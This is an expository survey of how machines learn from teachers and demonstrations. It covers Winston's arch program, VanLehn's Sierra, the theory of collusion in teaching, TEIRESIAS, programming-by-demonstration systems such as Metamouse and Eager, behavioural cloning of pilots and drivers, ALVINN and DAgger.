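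These objections are strong if the arch program is meant as a theory of how small children learn, which was part of Winston's interest in it. They matter less if the goal is to teach a machine. Winston (1978) later wrote that normally "both the student and the teacher must do some work" when knowledge passes between them. He placed kinds of learning on a scale, from a programmer doing everything to the learner discovering everything alone. The arch lesson lies in between. The teacher has to know the program's current description of an arch and find the drawing that corrects it, but does not have to write the definition in the program's own notation.

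Relying on a careful teacher is reasonable for blocks, where the teacher knows the definition in advance. To construct a near miss, a teacher has to know which differences matter, and teachers often cannot say which ones do. The method would not have worked for Samuel's checkers experts, who could not put their knowledge into words.

### Felicity conditions and Sierra

In his 2010 lecture, Winston paired near misses with another idea about what a learner can expect of a teacher. The idea came from Kurt VanLehn, who studied how children learn arithmetic while at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center. VanLehn's *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* treats classroom teaching as a kind of conversation. People in a conversation follow conventions they seldom notice. If a woman says she has two children, listeners assume she doesn't have five, although her statement would still be true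 if she did. Philosophers and linguists call such conventions felicity conditions. In teaching, they are the conventions that a cooperative teacher follows and the learner relies on.

VanLehn's *Human Procedural Skill Acquisition* (1983) proposed five felicity conditions, conventions teachers follow that help students learn, for skills such as arithmetic. One is that a lesson introducing something new shows all the working, even if later lessons teach pupils to do some of it in their heads. The condition that helped his program most was that each lesson adds at most one new subprocedure. He had noticed that arithmetic textbooks uniformly followed this rule.

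In subtraction, for example, a pupil handles a column in one of three ways. If the bottom digit is missing, the pupil copies the top one. If the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, the pupil borrows. Otherwise the pupil just subtracts. A textbook teaches these in separate lessons.

VanLehn built this convention into Sierra, a program that learned arithmetic procedures from worked examples. Suppose Sierra can already handle columns that need no borrowing, and the next lesson works through 52 − 17 and 83 − 49. Without the convention, the program could account for the lesson by storing two special cases, one for a 2 above a 7 and one for a 3 above a 9. These would fit both examples but would not help with 64 − 28. A learner that can add unlimited special cases never has to generalise. Because Sierra assumed that the lesson contained only one new subprocedure, it had to find one that covered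 both examples, such as borrowing whenever the top digit is smaller.

Sierra still had to learn when to use the new subprocedure. It did this by learning concepts from positive and negative examples, much as Winston's program had, but with version spaces. A faster way of updating the most general concepts later cut Sierra's learning time from 30 hours to a few minutes.

The convention limits how many things a lesson teaches, but the examples can still fit more than one rule. If every borrowing problem in a lesson has two columns, the column to borrow from is both the next one to the left and the leftmost one, and some pupils learn the wrong description. On 643 − 219, they borrow from the 6 instead of the 4 and get 334 instead of 424. VanLehn wanted Sierra to reproduce both correct subtraction and mistakes like this one, and he compared its performance with data from real pupils.

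A later experiment by VanLehn raised doubts about whether pupils need the convention of one subprocedure per lesson. Pupils whose lessons departed from it did better on a transfer task than pupils whose lessons followed it. This surprised VanLehn, and he suggested revising the theory. The result weakens the claim that textbooks follow the convention because pupils depend on it. It doesn't affect Sierra's use of the convention, which only requires that textbooks follow it.

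Teaching one subprocedure per lesson is a teacher habit, like the dog trainer's smile. But Sierra uses it to work out what the examples mean, and ends up able to solve problems that were not in the lesson, so this is not exploitation. (Learners that do profit from a habit at the expense of the task appear in several later experiments.)

### Teaching and passing the answer in code

Computer scientists who study the mathematics of teaching ask a related question about how few examples a teacher needs if the learner knows the teacher is choosing them helpfully. The difficulty is that if the teacher and learner can agree on anything in advance, they could use the examples as a code for the answer.

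Suppose each concept is "k or more", where k is a whole number from 1 to 10, and the teacher wants to teach "7 or more". An honest teacher can show two labelled examples, 6 as outside the concept and 7 as inside it. Only "7 or more" fits both. But the teacher and learner could agree that the number shown will always be 11 − k. The teacher then shows one example, 4, labelled as outside the concept. The label is correct, but it fits every concept from "5 or more" to "10 or more". The learner subtracts 4 from 11 and gets the right answer without using the label.

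Theorists call this a coding trick, or collusion. *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* points out that a human teacher and a machine might not be able to agree on such a code, because they may represent the concepts differently. A mathematical definition of teaching, however, has to rule it out.

Sally Goldman and David Mathias's *Teaching a Smarter Learner* (1993) replaced models in which a teacher's examples had to work for every learner consistent with them. In the new model, the teacher and learner are designed as a pair, but the learner must still reach the right concept if an adversary adds more correctly labelled examples to the teacher's set.

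The code fails this test because the adversary can add the true statement that 2 is not in the concept. In the code, 4 stands for "7 or more" and 2 stands for "9 or more". Both concepts fit both examples, and the learner cannot tell which number came from the teacher. The honest examples pass because only "7 or more" fits them, whatever correctly labelled examples are added. The four correctly labelled arch drawings pass for the same reason.

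The test also allows some conventions. For example, the teacher and learner might agree that the teacher will always show the smallest number in the concept. The teacher can then teach "7 or more" by showing only that 7 is a member. The adversary can add 8, 9 or 10 as further members, but 7 is still the smallest, so the learner gets the right answer. As with a felicity condition, the learner gets more from an example by knowing how the teacher chose it.

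Goldman and Mathias showed that in such pairs, a teacher with unlimited computing power can teach an efficient learner any class of concepts that an efficient learner could identify by asking a wide range of questions about examples. Other theorists later argued that some arrangements that look like collusion still pass their test, and proposed stricter tests.

Sierra would fail the test if the adversary could add any correct piece of arithmetic to a lesson. A correct worked example that needed a second new subprocedure would break the convention that Sierra relies on. The test is stricter than ordinary teaching, where nobody adds extra material to the textbook, but it shows that Sierra's convention makes the program depend on the teacher's restraint as well as the teacher's accuracy.

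### TEIRESIAS and the expert's omissions

Winston's program and Sierra both depended on the teacher to get the lesson right. At Stanford in the 1970s, Randall Davis wrote TEIRESIAS, a program that checked the lesson. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* describes the program, which helped experts add rules to knowledge-based systems. These systems reasoned with rules of the form "if these conditions hold, conclude this", and the best known was MYCIN, which advised doctors on bacterial infections.

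An expert using TEIRESIAS began with a case that the system had got wrong. TEIRESIAS showed which rules had led to the mistake, so the expert could see what was missing and add a new rule in a restricted form of English. Each lesson had a definite purpose, as Winston's near misses did, but the system's mistake determined what the lesson was about, so the expert did not have to plan a series of examples in advance.

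TEIRESIAS then compared the new rule with summaries of typical rules on each subject, which it had compiled from the rules already in the system. For example, most rules about the category of an organism that included the site of a culture and the type of infection also included how the organism had entered the body. If an expert's new rule included the first two but not the third, TEIRESIAS pointed this out and offered to add the missing condition, which the expert could accept or refuse. The system could also rerun the original case to check whether the new rule had corrected the mistake.

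A question like this can catch a slip that a passive learner would accept. Winston's program could not ask whether the teacher meant that an arch with a wedge on top was not an arch, and Samuel could not ask a dead master whether he had overlooked a better move. But TEIRESIAS judged new rules by their resemblance to old ones, so it would question a sound but unusual rule and would not ask about a factor that every expert had neglected. A similar program given the rules of backgammon experts in the 1980s would not have questioned one more rule in favour of slotting.

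## Programming by demonstration: Metamouse, Turvy and Eager

Experts who used TEIRESIAS had to write their corrections as rules. In the late 1980s several researchers tried to let ordinary computer users teach a program without writing anything. In this approach, called programming by demonstration, the user does part of a repetitive job by hand, such as tidying a drawing or reformatting a list of references, and the program works out how to do the rest. The user knows how to do the job, but a record of what she did once doesn't show what she would do the next time.

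### One action, many meanings

Suppose a woman drags a file named "Budget" from a folder to the bin. The file is also the first in the list, the newest and the largest. A recording of her action is consistent with instructions to delete the file with that name, the first file, the newest file or the largest one. Tomorrow these could be four different files. She probably won't say which she meant, because it is obvious to her.

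A demonstration can show which of eight actions is right, but only in the case demonstrated. To act in a new case, the learner needs a description of the action, and many descriptions fit the same recording, just as many concepts in a version space fit the same drawings.

In *Characterizing PBD Systems*, Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby give the example of a user who draws an arch. The first and last pillars are each 40 pixels wide and 120 high, and both stand inside a square with 120-pixel sides. They list six descriptions of the last pillar's width. Suppose the user then draws a second arch in the same order, on sloping ground. This time the square has 300-pixel sides, the first pillar is 50 wide and 240 high, and the last pillar is 180 high.

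| Description of the last pillar's width | Width in the second arch |
|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 40 |
| A third of its own height | 60 |
| A third of the square's width | 100 |
| The width of the first pillar | 50 |
| The width of the object drawn in the command before last | 50 |
| A third of the first pillar's height | 80 |

All six give 40 for the first arch. The second arch separates most of them, but two would still agree.

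A program can rank the descriptions by rules of thumb. Cypher and colleagues suggest one set of rules that favours relationships within a single object, and so selects "a third of its own height". Someone who recognized the drawing as an arch would probably expect the two pillars to match. Much of the difficulty arises because users see pictures and read words, while the program has only rectangles and strings of characters.

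### Metamouse

Metamouse, which first ran in 1988, automated repetitive work in a simple drawing program that had only boxes and lines. The user taught an on-screen turtle called Basil. Maulsby and Witten explain in *An Instructible Agent for Programming by Demonstration* that they reduced the number of possible interpretations of a demonstration by having Basil take account only of contacts between the object it was moving and other objects. A user who wanted equal gaps between boxes had to draw a spacer and push the boxes against it instead of just judging the gaps by eye.

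Maulsby and Witten adapted four of VanLehn's felicity conditions for Basil's teachers, who should give correct examples, show the steps as well as the result, draw hidden relationships to make them visible, and leave out irrelevant activity. When Basil found no useful contact, it reminded the user that it was short-sighted and asked for a construction.

In the main Metamouse example, a user called Pam wants to sort the bars of a chart by height. She draws a short line as a spacer and a longer line below the bars. She drags the long line up until it meets the top of the shortest bar, moves that bar against the spacer, and shifts the spacer to the bar's other side.

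Metamouse must infer from this one example which contacts matter. When the long line reached the top of the shortest bar, it also crossed the sides of the taller ones. The program sorts contacts into eight levels of importance. Contacts the action created rank above those that already existed, and precise contacts rank above loose ones, because a precise contact, such as a corner meeting a corner, is less likely to happen by chance. In Pam's chart, one neighbouring bar happens to be exactly twice as tall as the shortest, so the line meets its sides at their midpoints, and the program wrongly rates these contacts as important too. Basil marks important contacts with black tacks and the rest with white ones. Pam clicks on the two wrong black tacks to turn them white.

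When she picks up the long line a second time, the program matches this with her earlier action, and Basil offers to do the next step. The program has inferred that the line should move up and stop at the first bar it hasn't dealt with. Pam approves each step, and the loop ends when no bar remains above the line. She then shows Basil how to finish by deleting the two lines she drew.

When the user rejected a prediction, Metamouse treated it as a negative example and made its rules more specific, so that a rule applied only after a longer run of preceding actions. Pam's clearing up led to the same kind of change. She had always dragged the spacer after selecting it, but this time she deleted it, so the program from then on predicted dragging only if she had just moved a bar.

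Maulsby and Witten tried Metamouse with seven people: a graphic designer, three programmers and three geologists. They set six tasks, such as spacing boxes evenly and sorting them by height, and asked people to do each one by hand, then with Basil, then by hand again. The program often crashed, and they ended the trials early because it was already clear that it needed improvements.

Nearly everyone soon understood that they had to draw spatial relationships for Basil. They readily drew lines for alignment, but only one person invented a moving tool like Pam's long line. Nobody believed Basil knew about height, and all puzzled over how to express it through touch. Several said they would rather tell Basil such things in words.

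Metamouse could not begin a loop with an object it had already encountered in the same task, a hidden restriction that caused more trouble. One wedge-shaped tool for sorting boxes crossed most of them as the user drew it, which prevented Metamouse from automating the sorting. Users also tended to move all the boxes in a chart and then reconnect all the lines, but Metamouse could only learn to move one box and reconnect its line before starting the next.

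Metamouse's users were not bad teachers, but they had to adopt conventions that suited the program, including some that nobody had told them about. VanLehn, by contrast, had taken Sierra's convention from textbooks that already followed it. Even when a user corrected Basil by demonstrating the right action, the same ranking rules could lead to the same wrong conclusion. Metamouse could also reclassify a contact as important, without notifying the user, after she had marked it as incidental.

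Early prediction was more successful. It was meant to let users catch a misunderstanding before it became part of the procedure, and it also reduced the chance that they would confuse Basil by doing a step differently the next time. Users complained about Basil's failures to predict, but no one complained that it predicted too eagerly.

### Eager

Eager, which Allen Cypher developed at Apple, ran in the background and watched for repetition in HyperCard, a program that stored information on stacks of cards. It had no lessons and asked the user no questions. In *Eager*, Cypher describes a user making a numbered list of the subjects of her messages. She copies the first subject, goes to the list, types "1." and pastes the subject in. She does the same for the second message with "2.". When she reaches the third message, a small icon of a cat appears and the message's subject turns green, because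 Eager predicts that she will select it next. She selects it and returns to the list, where Eager correctly predicts that she will type "3." and paste. At the fourth message she is satisfied and clicks on the cat, and Eager writes a program that completes the list.

Eager looked for loops by comparing each new command with earlier ones. Two commands matched if they were of the same kind and their objects fitted a pattern, such as consecutive numbers or days of the week. Eager treated a match as the possible start of a second round and checked each later command against its counterpart in the first.

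The user selected words 2 to 3 of a line in the first message and words 2 to 5 in the second. These numbers alone don't determine what to select in the third message. But HyperCard also reported that the lines had three and five words, so both selections ran from the second word to the last. The second example ruled out the literal reading, "words 2 to 3", which a simple macro recorder would have kept.

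The green highlighting let users check Eager's guess without reading a description of it. As they kept working, each action either matched the highlighted item and confirmed the guess, or differed from it and led Eager to revise its program. However, the highlighting couldn't show where the program would stop. Cypher gives the example of someone who wants to delete every document in a folder and would be shocked to see the deletions continue across the whole disk. Eager therefore stopped at the end of the smallest structure that contained the items, such as the current stack of cards.

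Seven people who had heard nothing about Eager each did three repetitive tasks. Three clicked on the icon as soon as it appeared, three did several more steps by hand first, and one never clicked. They performed 17 of the 21 tasks correctly, and Eager detected the pattern in all 17, even though people used different strategies and made small slips. One person switched from the "Next" button to the "Last" command partway through, and others went past a card and had to go back. Eager ignored these differences because it treated a chain of moves between cards as a single move to the final card, and dropped a selection if the user replaced it with another.

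All seven felt uneasy when Eager took control. Cypher then made it save a copy of any stack it was about to change, and added a mode in which it paused for approval before each action. Eager had also sometimes appeared too early, after detecting a trivial pattern, so Cypher made it wait for two complete rounds, or three if the pattern was very simple. He planned further studies to test these changes.

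The three people who clicked right away handed the task to Eager without using the highlighting to check what it had learned. Showing a prediction early lets teachers catch a mistake, but some of them won't check the prediction.

### A person in the role of the learner

Metamouse's users had wanted a learner that could understand speech and learn from several examples. Before building one, Maulsby ran what designers call a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a researcher played the learner, an agent called Turvy. The researcher sat out of the user's sight with a second keyboard and mouse, and followed rules about what Turvy could notice, understand and infer. The users knew that a person was playing Turvy, but they soon spoke to it curtly and referred to it as "it".

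Maulsby's *The Turvy Experience* reports on four pilot users and eight users in the main experiment: three secretaries, four computer scientists and a psychology student. (*Teaching Agents to Learn*, by Maulsby and Witten (1997), gives seven for the main experiment.) The users taught Turvy up to six ways of reformatting a bibliography, from putting journal titles in italics to moving authors' initials after their surnames. Turvy could recognize words, punctuation and formatting but had no knowledge of authors, titles or dates. Maulsby also included awkward entries in the bibliography to cause Turvy to make mistakes.

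A user called Kate had to put a heading such as "[Agre 88]" above each entry. She copied the surname, then typed "88" and explained that she was adding the last two digits of the date. Turvy matched the words "last two digits" with the digits she had just typed, and concluded that every heading should contain 88. If she had copied the digits from the entry, Turvy could have identified their source. At the next entry, Turvy announced that it was about to type "88". Kate said no and selected the right digits. Turvy then suggested looking for two digits before the period at the end of the paragraph, and she agreed.

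The surname took longer. Turvy had learned from "Agre" to take the word before the first colon, which picked out the wrong person in an entry with two authors. Kate said that she wanted the first author's last name, which Turvy couldn't interpret. But she also mentioned the comma, so Turvy widened its rule to take the word before the first comma or colon. This rule then selected the "S." in "Michalski R. S." Kate told Turvy to take the first word, which was right for that entry but wrong for most of the others. Turvy proposed skipping back over words that end in a period, and she accepted.

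The last difficulty was the surname "van Lehn". Turvy asked why Kate had selected two words, and she could only answer that they made up his last name. It then asked whether it should look for the exact word "van". She hesitated and said yes, although that rule would miss a name with "de". Maulsby had deliberately made Turvy guess badly here to get users to explain more.

Kate's hints were accurate, but they often did not specify which text she meant or relied on knowledge that Turvy lacked. Maulsby and Witten (1996) conclude in *Learning agents* that people instinctively teach with such partial and ambiguous instructions.

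Maulsby had expected users to point at things as well, but they hardly ever did except to select text for editing. When Turvy pointed at a colon in the pilot sessions and asked if it was important, users thought it was about to copy the colon by mistake. Open questions such as "What's different about this case?" also confused them. Proposing a guess worked much better. Users almost always replied with the correct feature, even if Turvy hadn't mentioned it. Kate's answer about "van" shows the risk that a teacher may accept a poor guess because she can't think of a better one.

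The users also adapted to Turvy. The first time Turvy searched for something, it described what it was looking for, and the users picked up its vocabulary. Maulsby divided the sessions into 15 stages and counted the instructions that used terms Turvy understood, such as "before a colon", and those that used terms such as "author". The users came to use mostly Turvy's terms, even in tasks about names and dates. Pilot users, who heard less from Turvy, used its terms less. Maulsby cautions that the groups were too small and varied for statistical conclusions.

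Five of the eight main users were talkative and often described a task before starting it. The other three, all programmers, worked in silence until Turvy interrupted to say that it had seen these actions before. They were more likely to tell it to skip a difficult entry than to explain the entry. Some of the talkative users first tried to cover every special case in advance, but they learned to wait until Turvy made a mistake. As with TEIRESIAS, teachers found out what to explain next from the learner's mistakes. One pilot user refused to work with Turvy, convinced that a teacher would have to foresee every case, as a programmer does.

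The main weakness of the experiment is that a person played Turvy. Maulsby recognized that this person might unknowingly use more intelligence than the rules allowed. Most users also said they trusted Turvy to understand speech because they knew it was human.

### Cima and the value of a hint

Turvy's users taught it with both examples and advice, a combination that Lieberman and Maulsby (1996) also explored in *Getting Better*. Maulsby and Witten built Cima to find out whether a program could learn as Turvy did, and they describe it in *Learning to Describe Data in Actions*. In one example, a user wants Cima to find local phone numbers in a list of addresses. She selects a number that comes after "(617)" and says, "it follows my area code". Cima looks up the words it recognizes. "Follows" could refer to the text before the number or after it, and "area code" isn't in Cima's vocabulary. Cima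 therefore puts each possible reading through a series of tests.

The first test favours features that the user has suggested. If several remain, the second compares how well they fit the examples, using a measure called category utility:

P(positive example | feature) × P(feature | positive example)

Suppose there are four positive and four negative examples. A feature found in two positive examples and no negative ones scores 1 × ½ = 0.5. A feature found in all eight scores ½ × 1 = 0.5. One found in three positive examples and one negative example scores ¾ × ¾ = 0.56, so Cima chooses it despite the exception. Cima can then add a second feature to exclude the negative example. In the phone example, it first looks for numbers that follow a closing bracket, which wrongly includes a number in another area. When the user rejects that number, Cima narrows the rule to numbers that follow "617)".

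Maulsby and Witten tested Cima on records of what people had said and done while teaching Turvy, rather than with live users. It reached 95% of Turvy's accuracy in predicting which text the user wanted. But on average, adding hints to the examples did not significantly improve Cima's learning. Users had given some hints without referring to a particular example, and Cima applied these too widely and formed rules that were too narrow. The researcher playing Turvy had apparently interpreted such hints more cautiously without realizing it. Maulsby and Witten then changed Cima to prefer the features in these hints without having to use them.

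Their 1997 article nonetheless concludes that even ambiguous hints improve learning if the program can use other knowledge to interpret them. The average result doesn't support such a broad claim, though a well-placed hint clearly can help. With examples alone, Cima considered the area code only after the user rejected a prediction. When she pointed at "(617)" while giving the first example, Cima used the area code from the start.

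### Slips, and letting the user edit

Cypher and colleagues describe four ways in which users fall short of good teaching when they demonstrate a task. Users skip a step because the current example doesn't need it, as when someone who wants bold italics only applies italics because the text is already bold. They also do the steps in a different order each time, make mistakes, and do things unrelated to the task.

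Users had tested only one remedy for mistakes in demonstrations, Eager's tolerance of small slips. Another proposal was to have the program detect a mistake followed by its correction and remove both. Cypher and colleagues also mention learning methods that cope with faulty data, but these generally need many demonstrations. Samuel had plenty of checkers positions to average over, but Metamouse and Eager were built to save the user from doing a task more than two or three times.

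The user can correct the program that the learner has inferred. *Augmentation-Based Learning* (Oblinger, Castelli and Bergman, 2005) describes the method behind DocWizards, an IBM system that displayed the inferred program as a list of readable steps. In one example, a user wants to add a certain tag to every project in a programming tool. She starts recording and finds that the first project already has the tag, so she removes it and then adds it again. Two of the nine recorded steps belong only to the removal, so she deletes them and continues with the next project. DocWizards infers that the remaining steps form a loop over all the projects, and it doesn't restore the deleted ones.

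An ordinary learner might well restore deleted steps, because they are still in the original recording. DocWizards avoids this by relying only on the parts of earlier demonstrations that agree with the edited program. Later demonstrations can add steps and connections to that program but cannot remove any.

Users needed such corrections. In an earlier study of a related IBM system, every participant failed to record the demonstration the researchers wanted, and even the expert used for comparison failed 30% of the time. DocWizards also let users look through other candidate programs and choose one, but users did this far less often than they edited. Oblinger and colleagues found editing extremely useful in their own experience, but their user studies tested the whole system and did not measure how much the editing or the learning method contributed.

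Users can edit what a program has learned only if they can read it. A reward model in RLHF has no list of steps from which a labeller could delete a mistake.

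## Programs that copied pilots and drivers

Metamouse and Eager copied office jobs that a user could divide into steps. Pilots and drivers constantly make small corrections and can say little about how they choose them. From the late 1960s, researchers recorded people doing such work and had a program learn from the records which action to take in each situation, a method called behavioural cloning. The teacher only has to do the job, but the records cover only the situations that a skilled person gets into, and a learner that makes mistakes soon gets into others.

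### Learning to Fly

Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, altered a flight simulator to log pilots' control actions, and built autopilots from the logs. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe the experiment in detail. Three people each flew the same flight plan 30 times. They took off, climbed to 2,000 feet, levelled out, turned right towards a landmark, turned left to head back, lined up with the runway, descended and landed. A flight could contain up to 1,000 control actions, and the 90 flights gave about 90,000.

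Each time a pilot changed a control, the simulator logged 20 values. Fifteen described the aircraft, including its altitude, airspeed, compass heading and the tilt of its wings. The other five were control settings, including one for the rudder, which the pilots did not use.

The researchers logged each action with the state of the aircraft from a moment earlier, because pilots take at least a second to respond to something sudden. Pilots also anticipate, so nobody could tell exactly what had prompted an action. The researchers settled for a fixed delay, and the autopilot later acted with the same delay.

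A program called C4.5 turned the logs into decision trees, each a series of questions about the situation that ends in an action. It built 28 trees for each pilot, one for each of the four controls in each of the seven stages of the flight. One pilot's take-off tree for the elevator, which raises and lowers the nose, has only two questions. If the nose is more than 4 degrees above the horizon, the tree keeps the elevator level. If it is lower and the aircraft is moving, the tree pulls the stick back hard. Because of the delay, the nose usually went on rising to about 11 degrees, close to the pilot's usual angle.

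The trees could work together although nothing connected them. In the left turn, one tree banked the aircraft and another pulled back on the stick whenever the wings were tilted, which produced a coordinated turn. But the researchers had divided the flight into stages themselves and written code by hand that determined when each stage ended.

Each of the three pilots got a separate autopilot, trained only on that pilot's logs, because people flew the same plan in different ways. A pilot can hold a steady altitude by adjusting the throttle, since more speed gives more lift, or by continually adjusting the elevator. An autopilot trained on two good pilots who used different methods could fly badly. It might learn its throttle tree mainly from the pilot who left the throttle alone and its elevator tree mainly from the one who left the elevator alone, and then do nothing when the plane lost height.

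### The clean-up effect

The autopilots flew very smoothly, although the logs contained many actions that a perfect pilot would not have taken, because the pilots had been inconsistent and had made extra corrections after lapses of attention. A tree that fits every such action grows many small branches. The researchers cut back these branches, a step known as pruning, and pruned more heavily until the tree could no longer control the aircraft. They kept the smallest tree that still flew its stage properly.

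The clone performs more steadily than the person it copied, which Donald Michie, one of the four researchers, and his colleagues called the clean-up effect. *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills* quotes an explanation that Michie and R. A. Chambers gave in 1969, after teaching a program to balance a pole on a moving cart. The program sorted all possible situations into boxes, and in each box it pushed the cart left or right, whichever the person had done more often there. A person doesn't always act the same way in the same situation, and one wrong push can bring the pole down. The program always made the person's more frequent choice, so it could outperform its trainer.

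If the person pushes the wrong way one time in five, at random, and the record contains nine visits to a certain box, the chance that wrong pushes outnumber right ones is about 2%. The clone therefore learns the right push in about 98% of such boxes, although the person was right only 80% of the time. In the other 2%, it pushes the wrong way on every visit.

This works only for mistakes that tend to cancel out. The table shows three sets of recorded steering angles, in degrees to the right. In the first two sets, the correct angle is 10 degrees.

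| What the record contains | Angles | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 7, 12, 9, 13, 9 | 10 |
| The same slips by a driver who always steers 3 degrees too far | 10, 15, 12, 16, 12 | 13 |
| Two ways round a tree | −20, 20, −20, 20 | 0 |

In the third row, half the drivers pass a tree on the left and half on the right. All of them drive well, but a learner that averages their steering angles hits the tree. A learner that takes the most common action would pick a side, though it might still switch halfway if most drivers went the other way at the next spot.

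A 1994 review by Urbancic and Bratko, which Michie summarizes, covered cloning in pole balancing, flight, telephone-line scheduling and the control of a simulated crane. The clean-up effect appeared in all four tasks, but the method did not reliably produce a successful clone from a given set of records. In each task, the best clones came from the records of a single person. RLHF, by contrast, pools the judgements of many labellers, who often disagree.

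Cleaning up an expert's errors can even remove something useful. Michie describes a later version of the pole-balancing task in which players scored mainly by moving the cart back and forth across the middle of the track. A clone of an expert stayed near the middle, as the expert did, but balanced the pole more accurately. The expert's small errors and the pushes that corrected them had moved the cart across the middle. The clone made fewer errors, so it rarely crossed the middle and scored poorly. Michie commented that no one had told the clone what the exercise was for "besides mimicry".

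Bain and Sammut attribute the fragility of clones partly to their lack of goals. The trees link situations to actions but don't represent what the actions are meant to achieve. A clone can fail entirely in a situation outside the range of its training data.

### ALVINN

Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon University ran into this problem on real roads. His system ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) steered a converted Chevrolet van. *ALVINN* (1989) describes the first version, which learned from 1,200 simulated pictures of roads. It drove the van at 3.5 miles per hour along a 400-metre path through a wood, but the pictures took six hours of computing to make, and more complicated roads would have needed far more elaborate pictures. Pomerleau then had the network learn from a person at the wheel.

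The tiny network passed a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels through five intermediate units to 30 output units, which stood for steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. Pomerleau trained it to produce a hill of activity centred on the driver's steering direction, and the van steered towards the middle of the highest hill. This allowed finer steering than picking one of 30 directions. It would also help with the tree in the table, because drivers who went left and drivers who went right would produce two separate hills instead of one in the middle.

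In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau identifies two problems with learning from a good driver, even one who makes no mistakes. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network gets no examples of how to return there. On a long straight stretch, the network gets so many similar images that it forgets what it learned about bends and always steers straight ahead.

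Pomerleau solved the first problem by making up the missing situations. Software shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, to show the road as it would look from a van that had drifted. Each shifted image also needed a new steering direction, which the driver had not demonstrated. Pomerleau explains in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* that he calculated the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for, a fixed distance ahead. If that point were 20 metres away and the image showed the van 1 metre too far to the left, the network would learn to aim about 3 degrees further to the right.

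To address the second problem, he kept a buffer of 200 training examples. In each cycle, the original image and its 14 shifted copies replaced 15 old examples, and the network trained once on all 200. Ten of the 15 replaced examples were those on which the network made the smallest errors. On a straight road, these would mostly be views of straight road, so the examples of bends stayed in the buffer.

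This rule also protected the driver's mistakes. Drivers occasionally steer the wrong way for a moment, and the network cannot learn to fit such examples, so its error on them stays high. Under this rule alone, they would fill the buffer over time. Pomerleau therefore chose the other five examples to remove at random. Even so, removing five out of 200 at random is slow. A bad example from the first cycle would have had about a one in four chance of still being there after 50 cycles, roughly the length of the whole training.

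Training took about five minutes, with the person driving at 4 miles per hour. The network could then drive at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of the road that were not in its training data. Pomerleau trained separate networks for a dirt road, a bicycle path, a suburban street and a two-lane highway, and they drove for up to half a mile before the road ended or the van reached a difficult junction.

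One dirt road where the network trained had edges that were hard to make out, but a clear ditch on the right. The network drove well in the direction in which it had trained, but swerved from side to side in the other direction, where the ditch was on the left. Pomerleau examined the network and found that it had only weak detectors for the road and relied mostly on the ditch. The driver had steered correctly throughout, but every example came from one direction, so following the ditch fitted the examples as well as following the road did. Shifting the images could not expose this, because the ditch shifted along with the road.

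### Why small mistakes compound

ALVINN needed examples of recoveries because steering errors can compound. If a program steers slightly wrong, the next camera image shows the road from the wrong place, and the program is more likely to steer wrong again. A program that reads handwritten postcodes doesn't have this problem, because misreading one digit doesn't make the next harder to read.

Suppose a clone makes a mistake once in 1,000 steps, as long as it is in situations that its teacher's records cover. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would make 0.1 mistakes on average in a run of 100 steps. In the worst case, however, its first mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and it gets every later step wrong too. A first mistake at step 1 then costs 100 mistakes, one at step 2 costs 99, and so on. The chance of a first mistake at any given step is at most 1 in 1,000, so the expected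 total is at most

(100 + 99 + … + 1) / 1,000 = 5.05

That is about 50 times as many. In a run of 200 steps, the same sum gives about 20, so doubling the length quadruples the mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general result, which comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. With an error rate of ε in the teacher's situations and a run of T steps, copying can add a cost of up to T²ε. In some tasks the added cost does grow with the square of T, but in many it grows more slowly.

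### DAgger

In Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the learner makes mistakes and the teacher shows it how to correct them. The method starts with ordinary cloning. The clone then does the task, and the teacher supplies the action he or she would have taken in each situation the clone reaches. These examples join the earlier ones, a new clone learns from the whole collection, and the process repeats. DAgger thus uses situations that actually arise and corrections from the teacher, unlike ALVINN's training, which used shifted images to guess where the network might drift and a formula to compute the corrections. Ross and colleagues cite neither ALVINN nor *Learning to Fly*.

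If the learner errs in only 1 of every 1,000 steps in the situations it reaches itself, it makes 0.1 mistakes on average in a 100-step run and 0.2 in a 200-step run. The total harm stays low if the teacher could recover from any of these mistakes within a few steps. But if one mistake ruins everything that follows, as when a car goes over a cliff, the harm can still grow with the square of the number of steps, T.

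Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A person showed the correct steering with a joystick, and a linear formula learned to steer from a small colour image. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. Ordinary cloning did not improve with more laps, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after five rounds and never fell off after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which switched at random between clones from different rounds, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

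In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that could calculate the consequences of its moves. It always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. Ordinary clones sometimes got stuck against obstacles because no example showed how to get out. DAgger's clones also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner then supplied the missing jump. The best version covered an average of 3,030 units of distance, on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 long. In that version, the planner made some of the moves in the early rounds so that the clone wouldn't spend those rounds collecting examples from the same spot.

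DAgger is harder for a human teacher than cloning. A driver normally steers, sees what happens and adjusts, but in DAgger's later rounds the person has to keep giving the right steering for a kart that doesn't respond to it. *Deep AutoRally*, a study of a fast robot car, found that DAgger improved driving when the teacher was another control program and the task had a clear objective. For complex tasks with a human expert, the researchers preferred to learn from a fixed batch of demonstrations. DAgger also doesn't correct a teacher's bias, since a driver who always steers 3 degrees too far will do so in the new situations as well.

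### Language models that learn from their own text

In their third test, Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words one letter at a time, using the previous letter as a clue to the next. With ordinary training, which always supplied the correct previous letter, the program reached 83.6% accuracy. With DAgger, which supplied the program's own guess, right or wrong, it reached 85.5%.

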